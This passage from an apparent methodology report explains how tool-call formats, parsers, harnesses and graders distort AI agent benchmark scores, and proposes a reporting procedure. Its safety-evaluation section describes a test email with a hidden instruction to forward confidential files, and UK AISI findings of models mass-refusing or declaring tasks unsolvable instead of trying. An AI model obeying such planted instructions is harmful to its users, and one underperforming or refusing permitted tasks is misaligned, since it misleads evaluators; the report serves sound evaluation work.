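| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% |

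The 8.4% is a format artefact, because OpenCode's parser couldn't read the model's calls and most attempts contained no action it could run. The smaller drops in Claude Code and mini-swe-agent need another explanation. Thangarajah and colleagues think fine-tuning taught the models one harness's way of planning, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Their evidence is suggestive at best. When they told two other fine-tuned models to write a plan first, scores rose by only about 2 points. Plans from stronger models helped more, but those plans also bring in the stronger models' ability.

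A model that writes valid tool calls may still perform poorly in an unfamiliar harness. *Orchard* (2026) tested two models that scored 62–64% in OpenHands. Scale-SWE produced malformed calls in both mini-swe-agent and Kimi-CLI, so it had no usable score in either. OpenSWE-32B's calls stayed valid, but its score fell to 54.9% in mini-swe-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. A better parser might make Scale-SWE's calls usable, but it would not improve OpenSWE-32B's scores.

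Stopping rules can distort results as much as a parser can. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on writing missing methods in Django, a web framework. The model succeeded 64.1% of the time when it answered directly, but only 8.6% when it worked as an agent limited to ten steps. The paper suggests that it failed mainly because it ran out of steps. Such limits also affect how a study classifies failures. Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands-SDK at 40 turns but had no way to cap OpenCode, so runs that went on too long counted as out of turns in the first two and as timeouts or hangs in OpenCode.

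A harness can interfere with the grading. Pi and OpenCode gave agents one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, but the grader used another. In 13 of Dan and colleagues' runs, the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own version, the grader then crashed, and the run counted as a failure.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, offer a way to begin separating these causes. They call a run clean if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can read, whether or not the solution is right. The average score then splits into two parts:

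```
average score = (share of clean runs) × (average score of clean runs)
              + (share of other runs) × (average score of other runs)
```

Reporting the share of runs that finish without a crash or timeout, along with the score on those runs, separates harness failures from wrong answers by the model. It doesn't isolate the effect of syntax, because a run that finishes normally may contain 20 rejected edits before the one that worked. An evaluator also has to count rejected calls and check whether the edits inside them were right.

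Without that detail, a change in ranking is hard to interpret. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents respect constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in another harness, Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline. The leading model also changed, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4. The harnesses differ in prompts, tools and workflow, so the reversal could have nothing to do with syntax.

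Training on several harnesses should reduce such differences, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes its model's steady results across harnesses to varied tool schemas and interaction formats. But the gains can still differ between harnesses. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers trained it in several, including Claude Code and OpenHands. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compared KAT-Coder-V2.5's Dev version with the Qwen model it came from and found that the extra training added 3.4 points in Claude Code and nothing in OpenHands.

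## What makes a comparison fair?

There are four main policies for choosing a format, and each answers a different question:

| Policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Every model in its native format | What can the model do when someone sets it up properly? |
| One common format for all | How well does the model follow unfamiliar instructions about notation? |
| Several formats, with the range | How much does the result depend on the format? |
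| The setup of the intended deployment | How well will this model work in this product? |

### Four policies

Most readers consult a leaderboard to learn which model uses tools better. Testing each model in its native format suits that question, because the score then depends as little as possible on the separate skill of adapting to a new syntax. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), a government body that tests AI models, sets up open models this way. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the developer's recommended system prompt, decoding parameters and handling of earlier reasoning.

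When developers supply their own prompts, the models no longer take quite the same test, and a developer with a better prompt gets a better score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from Z.ai on three mathematics benchmarks. The prompt is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, yet scores were 5–10% lower without it. On one of them, SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and the four other models scored between 95.0% and 98.7%. A 5% drop would have moved GLM-5.2 from second place to last if the other scores had stayed the same.

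Checking each model's setup against an outside standard is fairer than giving every model identical text, which would match some models' training better than others'. To rule out configuration errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics problems. But none of these questions needs a tool call, so a server with no tool-call parser could pass the check. To check a setup for tool use, the evaluator has to reproduce a published tool-use score, as Mavrin did for gpt-oss-20b, or run a vendor verifier.

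When all models use one format, evaluators don't have to maintain dozens of handlers, and no model loses points because its handler is worse than another model's. Evaluators can also add a new model the day it is released. Design Arena's *Agentic Harness* describes a contest in which every model starts from the same project template and core tools, so that they compete "on equal footing".

A common setup is fair only if it is equally familiar to every model, and it almost never is. JSON inside tags favors a model trained on the Hermes format over one trained on separate blocks for each argument. Harness features can also make a comparison unfair. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the important context as the history grows. Testing every model without compaction would therefore understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

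Testing models in a common format can show that one follows that particular notation better than another. This is useful because developers often invent their own notations. But even a notation that no model has seen wouldn't show which model is better at using tools, because it would still resemble some training formats more than others.

Testing several formats takes more runs than testing one, but it shows whether one model's lead over another depends on the format. The range of a model's scores across formats depends on which formats the evaluator includes, since one absurd format can make any model look sensitive to format. Chance also widens the range. Suppose a model's true score is 70 in each of five formats, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The best and worst of the five results will differ by about 4.7 points on average, even though format has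 no effect. An evaluator can deal with both problems by choosing the formats in advance, reporting every score and comparing the range with the spread of repeated runs in a single format.

The fourth policy is the most useful to anyone who already has a product, because customers get the model and its software together. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* takes this approach by benchmarking open models on a developer's own tools. Such results don't transfer well to other products and can become outdated when someone updates the server. But a company choosing a model for its own customer-service system doesn't need results that transfer, and it can repeat the test after each update.

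Evaluations often mix these policies. CAISI uses each open model's recommended settings but runs every model in the same basic agent, a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and continues. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, harness and token budget.

For a public leaderboard, whose readers have different products, the best compromise is probably to report both a native-format score and a common-format score. Most readers can ignore the format if two models rank in the same order on both. If the order changes, any claim that one model is better should specify the format.

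### Formatting or help with the task?

When models are tested in their native formats, evaluators and developers can favour one model, deliberately or not. They may spend a week on one model's handler and an hour on another's, or include advice about the test in a template along with the notation.

In the June 2026 post *BlackBox Evaluation Benchmarks required?*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported signs of such advice. The user had examined templates that forum members shared for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, and thought some matched the cases in tool-eval-bench, a popular test of tool calling. One case checks whether a model handles simple arithmetic without a tool, and one template contained the instruction "Do not call calculators for trivial arithmetic". Another case checks whether the model infers that it needs a tool, and the same template explained when to use an email tool.

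The user then ran Qwen3.6-27B with six templates. The model scored 100 out of 100 with the template that contained the suspicious instructions. With the other five, which the user considered clean, it scored 13, 37, 50, 60 and 97.

The clean templates' scores spanned 84 points, while the suspect template beat the best of them by only 3. So a template can get nearly full marks without the hints, though a bad one can lose most of the marks. All six runs used the same tool-call parser, so the low scores could come from templates that led the model to write calls the parser couldn't read. The user didn't post the raw output needed to check this. The post also lists the same file path for the templates that scored 60 and 100, so readers can't be sure which file earned the perfect score.

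The post also doesn't prove that anyone set out to cheat. Telling a model not to use a calculator for trivial sums is reasonable advice, and its author may have written it after seeing a model waste calls. The user suspected people of optimising for the short version of the benchmark. The benchmark's developer replied that this version was only a quick sanity check and pointed to the full suite. The full suite is harder to tune for because it is longer, but its cases are also public.

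A workable rule is that a template may specify how to write a call, but not which call to write, what values to put in it or whether to make one. Applied to some examples:

| Text in the prompt | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "Put each call between these tags" | Formatting, so each model can have its own version |
| "Write whole numbers without quotation marks" | Formatting |
| "If a call fails, read the error and try again" | General help, so every model should get it or none |
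| "Write places as city and country" | Help with values, which belongs in the tool's description, where every model can read it |
| "Don't use a calculator for simple sums" | Help with the decision to call, so remove it or give it to every model and report it |

The rule resembles a distinction in guidelines from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2024) treats missing knowledge as easily fixable if adding the same text to every prompt, such as an explanation of how the tools work, would supply it. If the model needs a hint specific to one task, METR counts the failure as real.

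Some wording is hard to classify. The singular "a JSON for a function call" in BFCL's prompt for Llama 3.1 can discourage parallel calls, even though it looks like formatting. Under the rule, the evaluator should correct it because it affects which calls the model makes.

In doubtful cases, the evaluator can add the disputed sentence to every other model's prompt, translated into that model's notation. If the other models' scores rise too, the sentence was helping with the task. The evaluator can also try new questions on which the sentence would mislead, such as one where the user explicitly asks for the calculator. A template tuned to the old questions should do worse on these.

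Unequal effort is harder to remove. Giving each handler the same number of hours would favour models with simple formats. A better rule is to work on every handler until its prompts match the developer's reference and it loses almost no calls on a set of practice tasks. The evaluator then freezes all the handlers before running the real test. METR recommends the same separation between practice and test tasks for improving agents in general.

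### When the evaluation is about safety

Lost tool calls lower a model's rank by a few places on a leaderboard, but in a safety evaluation they can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model whose commands never reach the computer will fail every hacking test, however skilled it is.

Developers' incentives also depend on the test. They want high scores on leaderboards, so they have reason to find and fix format faults. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score may be convenient, and a fault that lowers it can go unnoticed. In its guidelines, METR warns evaluators against lowering the total score through their choice of which attempts to rerun or exclude. It regards a significant drop in the score after such changes as evidence of gaming.

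Faults can also be mistaken for good behaviour. Suppose a test email contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. If the agent obeys but the parser drops its tool call, no files are sent and the evaluator records that the model resisted the attack. Dropped calls can also look like refusals. On ten tasks in which a model develops software exploits, CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it began to refuse or stopped making tool calls. If the parser started dropping calls halfway through, the count would be the same as if the model had refused at that point. GLM-5.2 never refused, so this fault can't explain its result, but a low count for another model would need checking.

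One safeguard is a positive control, a harmless task that needs the same tools and the same kind of call. If the agent forwards an ordinary file when its user asks, the evaluator knows the software can carry out such a call. The control should also be about as long as the real task, because some faults appear only when the history already contains earlier calls.

A positive control doesn't distinguish a model that can't do something from one that won't. To separate the two, CAISI measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards around the models switched off, then measured their refusals with those safeguards on, as they would be for the public. The capability test measures what someone could get from the model with effort, while the refusal test measures what a particular deployment refuses to do.

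METR's guidelines also aim to measure what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra work. They sort failures into real ones, spurious ones (which are easy to fix and are weak evidence about ability), and trade-offs (where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another). METR classes wrong information about a tool's syntax as a bug, and bugs always count as spurious. The evaluator can fix the bug and rerun the task, repair the attempt and continue from there, or count the attempt as a success. If several versions of the harness exist, METR recommends using the one that performs best.

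METR warns that treating too many failures as spurious overstates a model's abilities, while missing some spurious failures understates them. In 2024 METR had not yet run a full evaluation using this method and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

When the evaluator can't repair the lost calls, reporting two bounds is more honest than a single score. If a model solved *s* of *n* tasks, and *u* of the failed attempts contain lost calls, then

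```
lower bound = s / n
upper bound = (s + u) / n
```

If a model solves 6 of 40 hacking tasks and some of its tool calls are lost in 10 of the failed attempts, its score without those losses would be between 15% and 40%. An evaluator whose alarm threshold is 25% can't conclude that the model is below it.

#### Two documented cases

When the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the model had several problems with tool calling and output formatting (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff ran practice tasks, read the results, adjusted the prompts and environments, and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the full test, so staff returned to the practice tasks and then reran the whole test.

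With these changes, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. But on the UK institute's software engineering tasks, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 67% for the best other model, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024). Both institutes caution that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests. They don't report scores from before the repairs, so readers can't tell how much the faults had lowered o1's scores or how much they still do. The error bars also leave out the effect of the agent's design.

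The other case comes from *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a paper by the UK institute, now the AI Security Institute. It covers 6,390 attempts by nine unnamed models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, one model, B4, did almost nothing but refuse. It usually sent its refusals through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Judged only by its tool-call count and pass rate, B4 would have seemed busy but incapable.

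Three other models, B1, B2 and B3, made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although they were instructed to make one in every message. UK AISI found very few errors in the parsing log, which rules out faults that the software reported but not calls lost without an error. The content of the messages is better evidence that the models had stopped trying. According to a language model's scan of transcripts from ten unsolved tasks, 20–60% of these models' messages declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

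UK AISI doesn't know whether the models would have solved more tasks without the refusals and missing calls, though it thinks B4 might have done much better. It advises evaluators to actively look for faults in their results, check those results by more than one method, and publish the outcome.

### Errors that correct formatting leaves in place

Even if every call reaches the grader intact, the grader may be wrong. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared the verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with the judgement of three experts who read the full records:

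| Benchmark | Method of grading | Tasks checked | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database state and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax trees and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

BFCL's fixed grading rules, not a language model acting as judge, produced the 20% error rate. Some of the rules compared whole objects when only a few fields mattered, or failed a model over a difference in punctuation.

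In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and marked the task as failed. All five tool calls had matched the reference. (The paper files this task under retail, although it concerns flights, so the audit has some slips of its own.)

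In another task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the expected result was an unchanged database. A harness that lost every tool call would also leave the database unchanged, so it could pass such a task too.

Wrong verdicts partly cancel out in the average score. Of the 11 wrong verdicts in τ²-Bench, eight marked a success as a failure and three marked a failure as a success, so the score was too low by five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points. The errors may not cancel equally for every model. The audit can't show whether they change a ranking, because it used only one model per benchmark.

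Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent acted differently from run to run, and the grader varied too. For each task, a language model wrote new criteria and then judged the attempt against them, so the same behaviour could be judged by stricter criteria in another run. Because each run repeated the whole process, the results don't show how much of the variation came from the agent and how much from the grader.

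For comparison, if each of the 95 tasks were an independent coin toss with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be

```
√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points
```

The benchmark's scores varied at least that much between runs. With this much variation and one run per model, the 95% interval for the difference between two models extends about 15 points either side. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes nine runs of each model. The interval covers only variation between runs on these tasks, not uncertainty about how the models would do on other tasks.

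Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as an improvement. It first checks facts about the final state, such as whether a file exists, and uses a language model to judge only what those checks can't cover. Its verdicts agreed with experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). Because the benchmarks used different tasks and Tool-Veritas's developers made the comparison themselves, this is better evidence for the design than for the size of its advantage over the other benchmarks.

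### A procedure

Official guidance on these points is still developing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduced a draft guide for public comment, acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has asked how testing several models should differ from testing one. A July 2026 guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves the design of agent harnesses to other documents. The following steps would catch most of the faults that evaluators have reported so far:

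1. Save the exact prompt and the raw output of every request, before any parser changes the text. Save the tokens too if the server provides them, since two strings can look alike but contain different control tokens.

2. Compare the prompts with the developer's reference code. Use at least a conversation without tools, one with a call and its result, one with an earlier call that has no accompanying text, and one with two calls at once. The tokens should match exactly, or the evaluator should be able to explain the difference. Then reproduce a published score that depends on tool calls. Some template faults are detectable without running a model. On 19 August 2026, toolcall-lint's *Tool-calling compatibility* (2026) loaded templates from 18 of 20 model repositories and recorded nine failures of its required checks.

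3. Count parse failures separately from wrong answers. Divide the failed items into requests that the server refused, calls that the parser missed, calls that broke the schema, valid but wrong calls, and replies with no attempt at a call. Keep a group for unclear cases, as NVIDIA does. Read some transcripts from every group, including the successes. UK AISI has released an open-source tool called Transect that helps with long ones.

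4. Test a second format on the same sample of items for every model. If the gap between two models moves by more than chance would explain, run the full test in both formats and report both.

5. Repeat the runs, and use their spread to decide how many are enough. Three runs may do for single calls with a fixed grader, but a benchmark as variable as LiveMCPBench needs more.

6. Publish the versions of the template and parser with the score, along with the other settings that someone would need to repeat the test.

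A useful report would include:

- the model's exact version, any compression of its weights, and the host or serving software;
- the template's version and a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does;
- the parser's name and version, and whether the server used constrained decoding;
- the system prompt, the tool definitions and their order;
- the decoding parameters, the reasoning setting and the rule for keeping earlier reasoning;
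- the harness, its retry rules and its limits on steps and tokens;
- the number of failures in each group, the score in the second format, and the result of every run.

The list should also name the client library, the code that sends requests to the server. In the forum thread *Introducing Tool Eval Bench CLI*, users traced a difference in behaviour to OpenCode's client library. Changing the library altered how OpenCode wrote out tool definitions and read replies, even though vLLM was still serving the model.

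Safety evaluators can't always publish everything. UK AISI withheld the wording of its system prompt because publishing it might make future tests less valid, but it gave the prompt's length and described its contents. An evaluator who withholds material can still publish hashes and failure counts, and let an independent reviewer inspect the prompts and raw output in private.
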